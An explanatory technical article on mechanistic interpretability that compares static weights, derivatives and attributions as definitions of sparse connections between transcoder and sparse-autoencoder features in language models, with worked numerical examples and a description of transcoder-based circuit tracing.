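# Static Weights, Jacobians and Attributions: Three Kinds of Sparse Connection in Neural Networks

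## How a language model computes, and what counts as a connection in it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns an input into an output, step by step. A neural network consists of many simple computing units, and numbers called weights set how strongly the activity of one unit affects another. Researchers look for circuits, which are small groups of units and the connections among them that together carry out one recognisable piece of the network's behaviour. A circuit is easiest to understand when each unit connects to only a few others, a property called sparsity.

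Papers on sparse connections in neural networks differ in what they count as a connection. Some count the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Others count derivatives, which measure how much one unit would respond to a small change in another while the network processes a particular input. Others count attributions, the amounts that units actually contribute to one another on a particular input. The same network can have few connections by one of these definitions and many by another. Most of this work concerns language models, so the differences are easiest to see once we know how a language model computes.

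### From text to a prediction

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. A final matrix, the unembedding, then turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

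*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the account of this process that most later work uses. It calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a matrix and writes back by adding its result, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers wrote. The stream does no processing itself, so the paper compares it to a communication channel. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

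This additive design lets a layer affect any later layer directly, because whatever it writes stays in the stream until another layer writes the negative of it. A researcher can multiply the matrix with which one layer writes by the matrix with which a later layer reads to get "virtual weights" between two layers that no stored matrix links. The additive design also leaves the individual coordinates of the stream without any special meaning in an ordinary transformer, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior.

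Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information from one token position to another and consists of several attention heads working in parallel. To choose which positions to read from, a head compares a "query" vector computed at the current position with a "key" vector computed at each position up to and including the current one, and turns the match scores into shares that add up to one. It also computes a "value" vector at each of these positions, averages the value vectors according to the shares, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Some heads read from the position of "Sally", because the token before it matches the current one, and copy "Sally" forward as the likely next word. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head reads from, and the value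 and output matrices determine what it copies.

The second part of a layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It typically contains about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The simplest common choice is the ReLU, which outputs zero when the sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. The neuron then multiplies its output by a second set of weights and adds the results to the stream.

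Because of the nonlinearity in an MLP, the effect of one unit on another depends on which neurons between them are above their thresholds, and that depends on the rest of the input. Without the nonlinearity, the MLP would amount to a single matrix multiplication, and a researcher could read its effect from that matrix. This dependence on the input causes much of the difficulty in the following sections.

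### Why single neurons make poor units

Researchers can record the activity of every neuron in a language model, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains. The model is still hard to understand because most neurons do not correspond to a single concept that a person would recognise. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

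The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for some property of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them, with a ReLU at the end. When all five features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, it kept extra features by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, features that overlap with it look slightly active too. If features are rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, and the ReLU can remove the small errors. The experiment proves that superposition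 can happen, but the researchers say it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks.

Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemanticity by training models in which few neurons are active at once, in the extreme case only one, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with an example. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The loss is lower in the second case, so the training objective of language models itself favours neurons with several meanings, and superposition cannot be the only cause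 of polysemanticity.

### Features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and looked for better units afterwards, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small separate network with a wide middle layer. It takes a vector $x$ of activations from the model and rewrites it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned, and $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this input. Training pushes on two things at once: the sum should come close to $x$, and a penalty on the size of the activations should keep most of the $f_i$ at zero. In their main example the model's only MLP layer had 512 neurons, and the SAE, trained on 8 billion activation vectors, gave 4,096 features in their place. Among these were a feature for Hebrew text and one for base64, a way of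 writing binary data as letters and digits.

A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an SAE reproduces the vector it receives. Both are trained with a penalty that keeps few features active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* so that researchers could trace circuits through MLP layers. An SAE describes the state of the model at one point, so a path between SAE features on either side of an MLP still has to pass through thousands of the original neurons, each with its own threshold. A transcoder stands in for the MLP's step of the computation, so the path can run through the transcoder's features instead.

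Both methods give approximations, and the features they find are not the only possible ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A feature for saying "during" should be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them, and features tended to be narrower in larger dictionaries. A circuit made of features therefore depends on the choices made in finding those features.

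### Circuits and how researchers test them

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a set of nodes joined by edges, where each node is a unit and each edge is a non-zero weight between two units. One of its example circuits closes a quoted string in computer code. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal forward, so that the model closes the string with the matching mark. Other researchers also describe circuits as nodes and edges but measure the edges differently.

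The usual test of a circuit is ablation, which means removing a unit or weight, or holding it at a constant value, and watching what changes. Gao and colleagues hold a unit at its average activation over the training text, which disturbs the rest of the network less than setting it to zero might. To test whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still does the task. To test whether it is necessary, they ablate only the circuit and check whether the model fails. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies ablation to single weights, removing them one at a time and measuring whether the model's prediction error rises or falls. The results of all these tests apply only to the text on which the researcher ran the model, so a unit that looks dispensable on one task may be essential on another.

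### Few active features, many connections

Training an SAE or transcoder encourages sparse features but not sparse connections between them. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about a pair of SAEs, one at the input of an MLP and one at its output. In the paper's experiments, 32 features are active on each side for any given token, so there are 32 × 32, or 1,024, possible dependencies between active input and output features. Each input feature affects many neurons and each output feature depends on many neurons, so the active features are densely connected.

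The number of connections grows quickly over a whole model. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token position in their replacement for the MLP layers, but even a short prompt can have millions of connections among active features.

Fixed weights between features are dense for a separate reason that does not depend on the input. All features affect one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so almost every feature that writes to the stream overlaps at least slightly with almost every feature that reads from it later. Many of the resulting connections are accidental, and better features alone would not remove them. These are called interference weights and are covered in a later section.

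Sparse weights and sparse activations are likewise separate design choices in the models that Gao and colleagues train from scratch. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, while up to one unit in four can be active at each place where they restrict activity. They found that sparser weights also made residual stream activity sparser, so the two properties are related in practice, but a researcher who has one still has to check for the other.

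### What "few connections" can mean

For example, we can ask how strongly an earlier feature that is active on Polish surnames connects to a later one that seems to respond to surnames generally.

One way to define a connection between an earlier feature and a later one is as a weight, or a product of weights along the path between them. Its value is the same for every prompt. "Few connections" then means that most of these numbers are zero, and a researcher could list everything that feeds into the later feature without running the model.

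A connection can also be defined as a sensitivity, meaning how much the later feature changes when the surname feature is raised slightly on a fixed prompt. If the neurons between them are below their thresholds on that prompt, the later feature may not change at all, while on another prompt it may change a lot. Under this definition, a model has few connections if, on each input, every later feature responds to only a handful of earlier ones. That handful can differ from input to input, so a model that is sparse in this sense on every input could still have a dense set of connections across all inputs combined.

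A contribution measures how much of the later feature's activity on this prompt came from the surname feature. If the prompt contains no Polish name, the contribution is zero, however large the weight. "Few connections" here means that a small number of contributions account for most of the output. This is the easiest kind of sparsity to get, because inactive features automatically contribute nothing. It is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole.

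### What the model does in general, and why it gave this output

Dunefsky and colleagues use Polish surnames to illustrate the limits of a result from one input. Suppose a researcher intervenes on a single prompt and finds that a Polish-surname feature causes a later feature to activate. On other prompts, English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, or the Polish-surname feature might be active while the later feature is not. The single experiment cannot rule out either possibility. Averaging over many prompts helps test the general claim but loses information about how much the connection mattered on any particular prompt.

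Fixed weights, by contrast, are the same for every input, which is why *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes them as the natural thing to study for anyone who hopes to read a network like a computer program. But a weight alone does not show which of its possible effects occurred. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so even someone who knew every weight would still have to run the model to explain a given answer.

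Ideally researchers would explain both a model's individual outputs and the model as a whole, but in practice many of them settled for explaining individual outputs first, partly out of necessity. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they ask readers to treat as preliminary, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say their group studied attributions on individual prompts mainly to avoid the clutter in fixed weights. They suspect this clutter may be the fundamental bottleneck for any analysis of a whole model.

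## Weight, derivative and attribution: definitions and a worked example

This section considers two transcoder features at the same token position, a source $j$ in an early layer and a target $i$ in a later one. Each feature has two learned vectors, an encoder $e$ that determines what it reads from the residual stream and a decoder $d$ that determines what it writes to the stream. The dot product of $e$ with the residual stream (the sum of the products of matching entries) is the feature's pre-activation $h$. The feature is active only if $h$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. An active feature multiplies $d$ by its activation $a$ and adds the result to the stream.

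Because the stream is a sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, the target's pre-activation is a sum too:

$$h_i = \sum_j a_j\,(d_j \cdot e_i) + r_i .$$

The sum runs over the transcoder features of earlier layers. The remainder $r_i$ is the target's input from everything else, including the token embedding, the attention heads and the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoders fail to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues then apply a JumpReLU, which sets the activation $a_i$ to $h_i$ when $h_i$ is above the threshold and to zero otherwise. Dunefsky and colleagues add a learned constant to $h_i$ and apply an ordinary ReLU. In both cases the slope is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it.

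The virtual weight from source to target is the dot product in the sum,

$$V_{ij} = d_j \cdot e_i .$$

The static weight contains only learned vectors, so it is the same for every input. In the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues train, one feature writes to several later layers. To get the weight, they sum the source feature's decoders for the layers between its own and the target's, then take the dot product of that sum with the target's encoder vector $e_i$.

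The derivative is the change in the target's activation per unit of change in the source's activation, on a particular input $x$:

$$D_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial a_j} = g_i(x)\,V_{ij} ,$$

where the gate $g_i(x)$ is 1 if the target is active on $x$ and 0 if it is not. The table of these derivatives for all sources and targets on one input is the Jacobian.

The attribution is the amount that the source contributes to the target on that input:

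$$A_{ij}(x) = a_j(x)\,g_i(x)\,V_{ij} .$$

For an active target, the attribution is the source's activation times the virtual weight, and only the activation depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues derive this factorisation and treat it as the main advantage of transcoders, because the weight describes the connection in general and the activation shows how much it matters on the current input. The derivation replaces the MLP's output with the transcoder's, so it is only as accurate as the transcoder's approximation of the MLP. It also ignores the learned constant, which no source contributes.

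Ameisen and colleagues leave out the gate because they measure contributions to $h_i$, not to $a_i$. Their graphs contain only active features, so the two conventions give the same number for every target in a graph. The conventions differ for a target below its threshold, which still receives contributions when the gate is left out, although these have no effect on anything later.

### Nonlinearity inside a unit or between units

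The formulas above are simple because the path from the source's activation to the target's pre-activation involves only addition and a dot product. The only threshold is the target's own, applied after the pre-activation.

Now suppose that the source is a feature of an SAE at the input of an MLP, and the target a feature of another SAE at the MLP's output. The source's decoder enters the MLP, passes through every neuron, and only then reaches the target's encoder. Farnik and colleagues work out the derivative for this arrangement. When both features are active, it is

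$$D_{ij}(x) = \sum_n (e_i \cdot w^{\text{out}}_n)\;\phi'(z_n)\;(w^{\text{in}}_n \cdot d_j) ,$$

where $n$ runs over the MLP's neurons, $w^{\text{in}}_n$ and $w^{\text{out}}_n$ are the weights with which neuron $n$ reads and writes, $z_n$ is the neuron's total input, and $\phi'$ is the slope of its nonlinearity at that input. The two dot products are fixed, but the slope between them changes with the input.

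Suppose the MLP has two ReLU neurons, and the fixed parts multiply to 0.9 for one neuron and −0.4 for the other. The derivative is then 0.9 if only the first neuron is on, −0.4 if only the second is on, 0.5 if both are on and 0 if neither is. The same source can therefore excite the target on one input and inhibit it on another, so this pair has no single static weight. Setting every slope to 1 and multiplying the matrices gives 0.5, which is correct only on inputs that turn on both neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues make the same point about attributions between SAE features, where the activation and the derivative both vary with the input.

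A transcoder avoids the problem by moving the nonlinearity so that each threshold is inside a unit of the circuit. The original neurons have the same advantage, and the virtual weight between neurons in two different MLP layers is a valid static weight. It is hard to interpret only because the neurons are polysemantic.

### A worked example

Let the residual stream have two dimensions. Three source features write to it, two target features read from it later, and nothing else writes to it. Each target has a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.9. The virtual weights are:

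| | Source 1, decoder (1, 0) | Source 2, decoder (0, 1) | Source 3, decoder (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1, encoder (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Target 2, encoder (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

Five of the six weights are non-zero, because three directions share two dimensions.

The example uses three inputs. On the first, only source 1 is active, with activation 2. On the second, only source 3 is active, with activation 1. On the third, source 1 has activation 2 and source 2 is barely active, at 0.05. Each triple in the table lists the values for sources 1, 2 and 3 in order.

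| Source activations | Target | Pre-activation | Derivatives, all sources | Derivatives, active sources only | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 (active) | 1, 0, 0.6 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.6 (active) | 0.8, 0.6, 0.96 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1.6, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.6 (inactive) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.96 (active) | 0.8, 0.6, 0.96 | 0, 0, 0.96 | 0, 0, 0.96 |
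| (2, 0.05, 0) | 1 | 2 (active) | 1, 0, 0.6 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| (2, 0.05, 0) | 2 | 1.63 (active) | 0.8, 0.6, 0.96 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 1.6, 0.03, 0 |

If we include all sources, the derivatives for an active target are its row of virtual weights, and those for an inactive target are all zero. So on the first and third inputs the Jacobian is as dense as the weights. It becomes sparser if we keep only active sources. Farnik and colleagues do this by differentiating a function that first sets all but the $k$ largest source activations to zero. They include this step partly for speed and partly because switching on an extra source would give more than $k$ active features, which their SAE cannot produce.

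The weight of 0.6 from source 3 to target 1 has no effect on these inputs. Source 3 is silent on two of them, and on the other it raises target 1 only to 0.6, which is below the threshold. The weight could matter on a different input, for example if source 3 had an activation of 2. But if source 3 never went above 1.5 on real text and was never active at the same time as source 1, the weight would never have an effect, and we could not tell this from the weights alone.

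A derivative can mislead about importance. On the third input, the derivative of target 2 with respect to source 2 is 0.6, not much less than the 0.8 for source 1. But source 2 is hardly active, at 0.05, so its attribution is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, compared with 1.6 for source 1.

### What implies what

On a direct path between transcoder features, a virtual weight of zero gives a zero derivative and a zero attribution on every input, since both are multiples of the weight. In the example, source 2 therefore cannot affect target 1. If the derivative is zero on a given input, the attribution is also zero there.

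A zero attribution does not imply a zero derivative, because the source may be inactive even though the target would respond if the source were active. A zero derivative does not imply a zero weight, because the target may be below its threshold even when the weight between them is large. So a network with dense weights can still have few non-zero attributions on one prompt, whereas a network with few non-zero weights has few on every prompt.

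These implications apply only to exact zeros. A small weight need not mean a small attribution, because a weight of 0.05 from a source with activation 40 contributes as much as a weight of 1 from a source with activation 2. Ranking connections by weight can therefore give a quite different list from ranking them by attribution.

The implications also depend on the path being direct. If source $j$ excites a feature $m$ in a layer between, and $m$ excites target $i$, then $j$ affects $i$ by $V_{im}\,g_m\,V_{mj}$ per unit of activation, even if $V_{ij}$ is zero. This effect is present only when $m$ is active, so a total derivative, which includes such indirect paths, depends on the input in a way that the direct derivative does not.

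Farnik and colleagues state the corresponding rule for their setting, where neurons lie between the units. If each output feature depends on only a few input features, the Jacobian must be sparse. But a sparse Jacobian does not prove that the dependencies are few, because a derivative describes only the effect of small changes around the current state. On the second input above, target 1 has a derivative of zero with respect to source 3, yet increasing source 3 from 1 to 1.6 raises the target's pre-activation to 0.96 and turns the target on.

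Sparse matrices can also multiply to a dense one. Suppose 100 source neurons write to only one of 100 stream channels, and 100 target neurons read from only that channel. The writing and reading matrices each have 100 non-zero entries out of 10,000, or 1%. In their product, which holds the virtual weights between neurons, all 10,000 entries are non-zero. Whether this network counts as sparse depends on whether the channel is treated as a unit. If it is, the circuit has 200 edges that all meet at one node. Otherwise, it has 10,000 edges, because every source connects to every target.

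Two features can also be disconnected even though both use every channel of the stream. For example, a decoder (0.6, 0.8) and an encoder (0.8, −0.6) have no zero entries, but their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

### What freezing attention and normalisation leaves out

So far the source and target have shared a token position. A source at an earlier position can reach the target only through attention. If a head sits on the path, the source's contribution is

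$$a_j \times s \times (e_i \cdot W_{OV}\, d_j) ,$$

where $s$ is the share of attention that the target's position gives to the source's position and $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The bracket is a static weight for this particular head. The share changes from prompt to prompt, so a bracket of 0.5 gives an effective weight of 0.45 when the share is 0.9 and of 0.05 when the share is 0.1. A path through two heads carries two such shares.

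Ameisen and colleagues define the weight in their attribution graphs as the sum over all paths of this kind, including the path that stays in the residual stream. This sum is exact for a given prompt but changes between prompts, so it is a derivative and not a virtual weight, although they call it "(virtual)". The two are equal when no attention head lies on the path.

To get these derivatives, they freeze the attention pattern, which means they run the model, record the attention shares, and then treat them as constants. In the real model, raising a source feature can change both the information at a position and how much a head reads from that position, and either change can affect the head's output. Freezing keeps only the first effect. Dunefsky and colleagues also freeze attention, and point out that this prevents them from finding out how features combine to direct a head's attention.

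Sometimes the discarded part is the interesting one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text about Aunt Sally, their graph had edges from features for "Sally" to features for saying "Sally", but it left out the match on "Aunt" that explains why the model attended there. For a multiple-choice question on the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. With further work they found three features that appear to fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. An attribution of zero in such a graph is therefore no evidence that a unit is unimportant. Their usual perturbation experiments also keep the attention pattern fixed, so they would not expose the omission.

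Including attention would complicate the definitions. An attention score depends on the product of a query and a key, so neither has a separate contribution. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing scores to pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

The other frozen quantity is the normalisation scale. Transformers typically divide the stream by a number computed from the stream itself before each layer reads it. Holding this number constant multiplies all the direct weights into a target by the same factor, so the sources keep their relative importance. But this ignores how one feature can weaken the others by increasing the stream's norm.

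Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and normalisation divides by its length, 5. If we freeze the 5, the derivatives of the first and second normalised coordinates with respect to the first stream coordinate are 1/5 = 0.2 and 0. If we let the length vary, they are 0.128 and −0.096. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that missing normalisation is one reason the sizes of effects in their frozen model differ so much from those in the original model, even when the directions agree reasonably well.

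### Rescaling a unit

The scale of a feature is partly arbitrary. A ReLU satisfies $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the network's output on any input. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a short proof. The same holds for a JumpReLU if one also multiplies its threshold by $c$.

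When we rescale the source by $c$, its activation grows by a factor of $c$, while its virtual weights to later units and the derivatives of those units with respect to it shrink by the same factor. The attributions do not change, because the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel. When we rescale the target by $c$, its incoming weights, derivatives and attributions all grow by a factor of $c$. In both cases, a source's share of the target's total input stays the same.

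In the worked example, let $c = 10$ for source 3. Its decoder becomes (0.06, 0.08), and its activation on the second input becomes 10. Its weights fall from 0.6 and 0.96 to 0.06 and 0.096, while its attribution to target 2 is still 0.96. The network computes the same function and still has five non-zero weights, but only three of them are now above 0.1, down from five.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on shrinking networks by removing units, applies this argument to measures of importance. If we rank units by the variance of their activations, we can get almost any order by rescaling each unit independently. The ranking becomes stable if we multiply each variance by the squared length of the unit's outgoing weight vector. Attribution is stable for the same reason, since it multiplies an activation by its downstream effect.

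A count of large weights or large derivatives is meaningful only if researchers fix the scale of the units. Farnik and colleagues reset every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. Ameisen and colleagues use a sparsity penalty that depends on each feature's activation times the length of its decoder vector, so shrinking the activation and lengthening the decoder vector by the same factor does not reduce the penalty.

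Even when the scale of the units is fixed, a method that penalises derivatives could make them all smaller without making them sparser. Farnik and colleagues checked for this by comparing several norms of the Jacobian. Some add up all the entries, while others depend almost entirely on the largest ones. If the whole matrix had only shrunk, all the norms would have fallen by about the same proportion. They found that the Jacobian shrank slightly, but most of the change was a real increase in sparsity.

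### When an attribution equals the effect of removing the source

Attribution can be read as an estimate of how the target would change without the source. The estimate is exact if the target responds linearly as the source's activation goes from its present value to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves this for linear models, where activation times derivative equals the change from setting an input to zero.

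An input's attribution, its activation times the derivative, generally differs from the effect of removing that input because the response is curved. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that activation times derivative keeps only the first-order (slope) term of a Taylor series, while the effect of removal also includes the higher-order terms for that input, which capture curvature and so on. If the response is $a^2$ and $a$ is 3, the slope is 6 and the attribution is 18, but removing the input changes the response by only 9.

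The only nonlinearity on a direct path between transcoder features is the target's threshold. The attribution therefore equals the effect of removing the source exactly when the target is active and stays active after the removal. On the third input of the worked example, removing source 2 lowers target 2 from 1.63 to 1.6, and the change of 0.03 equals source 2's attribution. Removing source 1 leaves target 2 with a pre-activation of 0.03, which is below the threshold, so its activation falls from 1.63 to 0, while source 1's attribution is 1.6.

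Attribution and removal effect can differ by much more. Let sources 1 and 3 have activations of 0.5 and 0.6. Their attributions to target 2 are 0.4 and 0.576, which give it a pre-activation of 0.976. Neither source can activate the target alone, so removing either one turns it off and lowers its activation by 0.976. The two removal effects therefore add up to twice the target's activation, while the attributions add up to the activation itself. Both measures are correct, but attribution divides the target's activation among its sources, and removal measures how much of that activation is lost without each source.

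With the ReLU that Dunefsky and colleagues use, the attribution can instead be larger than the effect of removing the source. If target 1 had a ReLU with a constant of −0.9, source 1 at activation 2 would give it an activation of 1.1. The attribution is 2, but removing source 1 can lower target 1's activation by at most 1.1.

Attribution can miss an inhibiting source. If a source with a negative weight holds a target below its threshold, the gate is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though removing the source would turn the target on. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this when studying hallucination, where features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. Their graphs show only active features, so the suppressed ones are missing unless the researcher adds them by hand.

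Farnik and colleagues have some evidence on how often these cases matter in practice for paths through a real MLP. They took 10 million pairs of active features in one layer of Pythia-410m, an open language model. For each pair they subtracted 1 from the source's activation, whose median was 2.5, and measured the change in the target. In 97.7% of pairs the derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly.

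Most of the exceptions they examined in a smaller model were pairs with a derivative near zero but a large change. In these pairs, the response resembled a JumpReLU and the source was close to the point where the target drops to zero, as in the example above. This is encouraging evidence that derivatives are a useful guide to moderate changes in one source. It is weaker evidence about removing several sources at once, or about removing one source entirely, since some sources in their examples have activations of around 20.

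### What a sparsity figure is a fraction of

Reports usually give sparsity as a percentage, which depends on which pairs we count in the denominator. On the first input of the worked example, two attributions are non-zero. The density is therefore one third if we count all six pairs, and 100% if we count only the two pairs in which both features are active.

Farnik and colleagues describe typical SAEs with about 32,000 features on each side of an MLP, which makes about a billion pairs. On a given token, only the 1,024 pairs in which both features are active can have a non-zero derivative. Even if all of them did, the Jacobian would be 99.9999% zeros. Any two SAEs with so few active features would give that figure, whatever the MLP computes. Farnik and colleagues therefore use the 1,024 active pairs as the total when they calculate percentages. Their method does not make the derivative between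 two active features exactly zero, so they count how many derivatives exceed a small threshold such as 0.01.

The denominator for weights is different. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, one in a thousand of all stored weights is nonzero. This fraction does not directly give the density of virtual weights between neurons, which could be far higher if many neurons share a channel.

The natural denominator for an attribution graph is the number of edges between active units on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs to the units and edges that most influence the output, counting influence along all paths. Their default settings remove about nine in ten units and keep about one edge in 500. They set the cutoffs by hand, aiming to keep units that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then edges that account for about 98% of what remains. The one in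 500 is a share of the edges between units active on that prompt, and it would change with the cutoffs and the length of the prompt.

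## Transcoders: fixed weights between sparsely active features

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three language models and developed a circuit analysis method that uses the transcoders. Other researchers had suggested transcoders earlier but had not explored the idea in detail.

### Architecture and training

A transcoder has one wide hidden layer. For an MLP input $x$ it computes

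$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one feature's encoder vector, each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder vector, and $a(x)$ lists the features' activations. Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|a(x)\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second adds up the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The language model itself stays unchanged. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, and Dunefsky and colleagues gave its transcoders 32 features per dimension, or 24,576 per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses this design, with 163,840 features in each ReLU transcoder.

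This loss does not make the weights between features sparse, because its penalty applies only to activations. Each layer's transcoder is also trained separately, so no loss includes the dot product of a decoder vector in one layer and an encoder vector in a later layer. Between two layers of GPT-2 small there are about 604 million of these products, and many of the non-zero ones are interference weights.

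Connections measured between SAE features on either side of an MLP hold for only one prompt. The attribution between two transcoder features, however, is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, $d_j \cdot e_i$. Researchers can compute this weight without running the model, and Dunefsky and colleagues base their circuit analysis on it.

### Tracing a circuit back from one feature

The method of Dunefsky and colleagues starts from a target feature, a prompt and a token position where the target is active. They run the model once, store its activations, and score everything that could have contributed to the target directly. For a transcoder feature in an earlier layer at the same position, the score is the attribution just described. For an attention head that reads from an earlier position, the score is

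$$s \,\bigl(W_{OV}^{\top}\, e_i\bigr)\cdot x ,$$

where $x$ is the stream at the earlier position and $s$ is the share of attention that the head gives to it. The method freezes $s$ and the normalisation scale at their values in the stored run.

The algorithm keeps the $N$ highest-scoring contributors and repeats the search for each, replacing the target's encoder vector with a new vector. If the contributor is a transcoder feature $m$, the new vector is $V_{im}\,e_m$, the encoder vector of $m$ scaled by the weight from $m$ to the target. If it is an attention head, the new vector is $s\,W_{OV}^{\top}e_i$. The dot product of the new vector with the output of any earlier component gives that component's contribution to the original target along this path.

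For example, if feature $m$ has activation 8 and a weight of 0.5 to the target, it contributes 4, and the new vector is $0.5\,e_m$. If a layer-0 feature has activation 10 and a weight of 0.6 to $m$, it contributes 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 to the target through $m$. The remaining 1 of $m$'s contribution comes from its other inputs and its learned constant.

In each round, the algorithm extends every path by one step and keeps only the $N$ best. After a set number of rounds, a second procedure merges the paths into one graph. It sums each node's attributions across the paths that contain it, counting shared stretches of path only once. The search is greedy, so it can miss a source whose effect is spread over many weak paths. The published pseudocode also ranks contributions by signed value, so it would discard a source that strongly inhibits the target.

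Dunefsky and colleagues connect features to tokens using what they call de-embeddings. They take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Each product is that token's direct effect on the feature, and computing it requires no prompt. For one feature of the layer-0 transcoder in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

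De-embeddings are most informative in layer 0, where features tend to respond to single tokens. For a feature in a later layer, the researchers usually find the layer-0 features with the largest static weights to it and read their de-embeddings. They can do the same through an attention head by leaving out $s$, since $W_{OV}^{\top}e_i$ is a fixed vector.

### Reading a feature without seeing the text

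Someone who has already seen the text that activates a feature may notice only the parts of a circuit that fit that text. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine "blind case studies" on randomly chosen features of the layer-8 transcoder in GPT-2 small. They could not see the tokens of any prompt, and referred to prompts and positions by number. They could run the model on these prompts and use the resulting activations and circuits, as well as anything computed from weights alone.

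Their main example is feature 355. The table separates the steps that needed activations from those that needed only static weights.

| Step | Information used | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Find a prompt on which feature 355 is strongly active | Activations on hidden prompts | Prompt 5701, position 37, with activation 11.91 |
| Trace the circuit at that position | Activations and attention shares on the hidden prompt, with static weights | Contributions from position 37 itself and from earlier ones such as 31, 35 and 36 |
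| Read the de-embeddings of two layer-0 features that contribute at position 37 | Static weights | Variants of a semicolon |
| Find the layer-0 features with the largest weights to a layer-6 feature that also contributes there | Static weights | The same two semicolon features |
| Read the de-embeddings of layer-0 features that contribute from positions 36 and 31 | Static weights | Years such as 1973, and an opening parenthesis |
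| Find the layer-0 features with the largest weights to a layer-6 feature that contributes from position 35, and read their de-embeddings | Static weights | Eastern European and English surnames |

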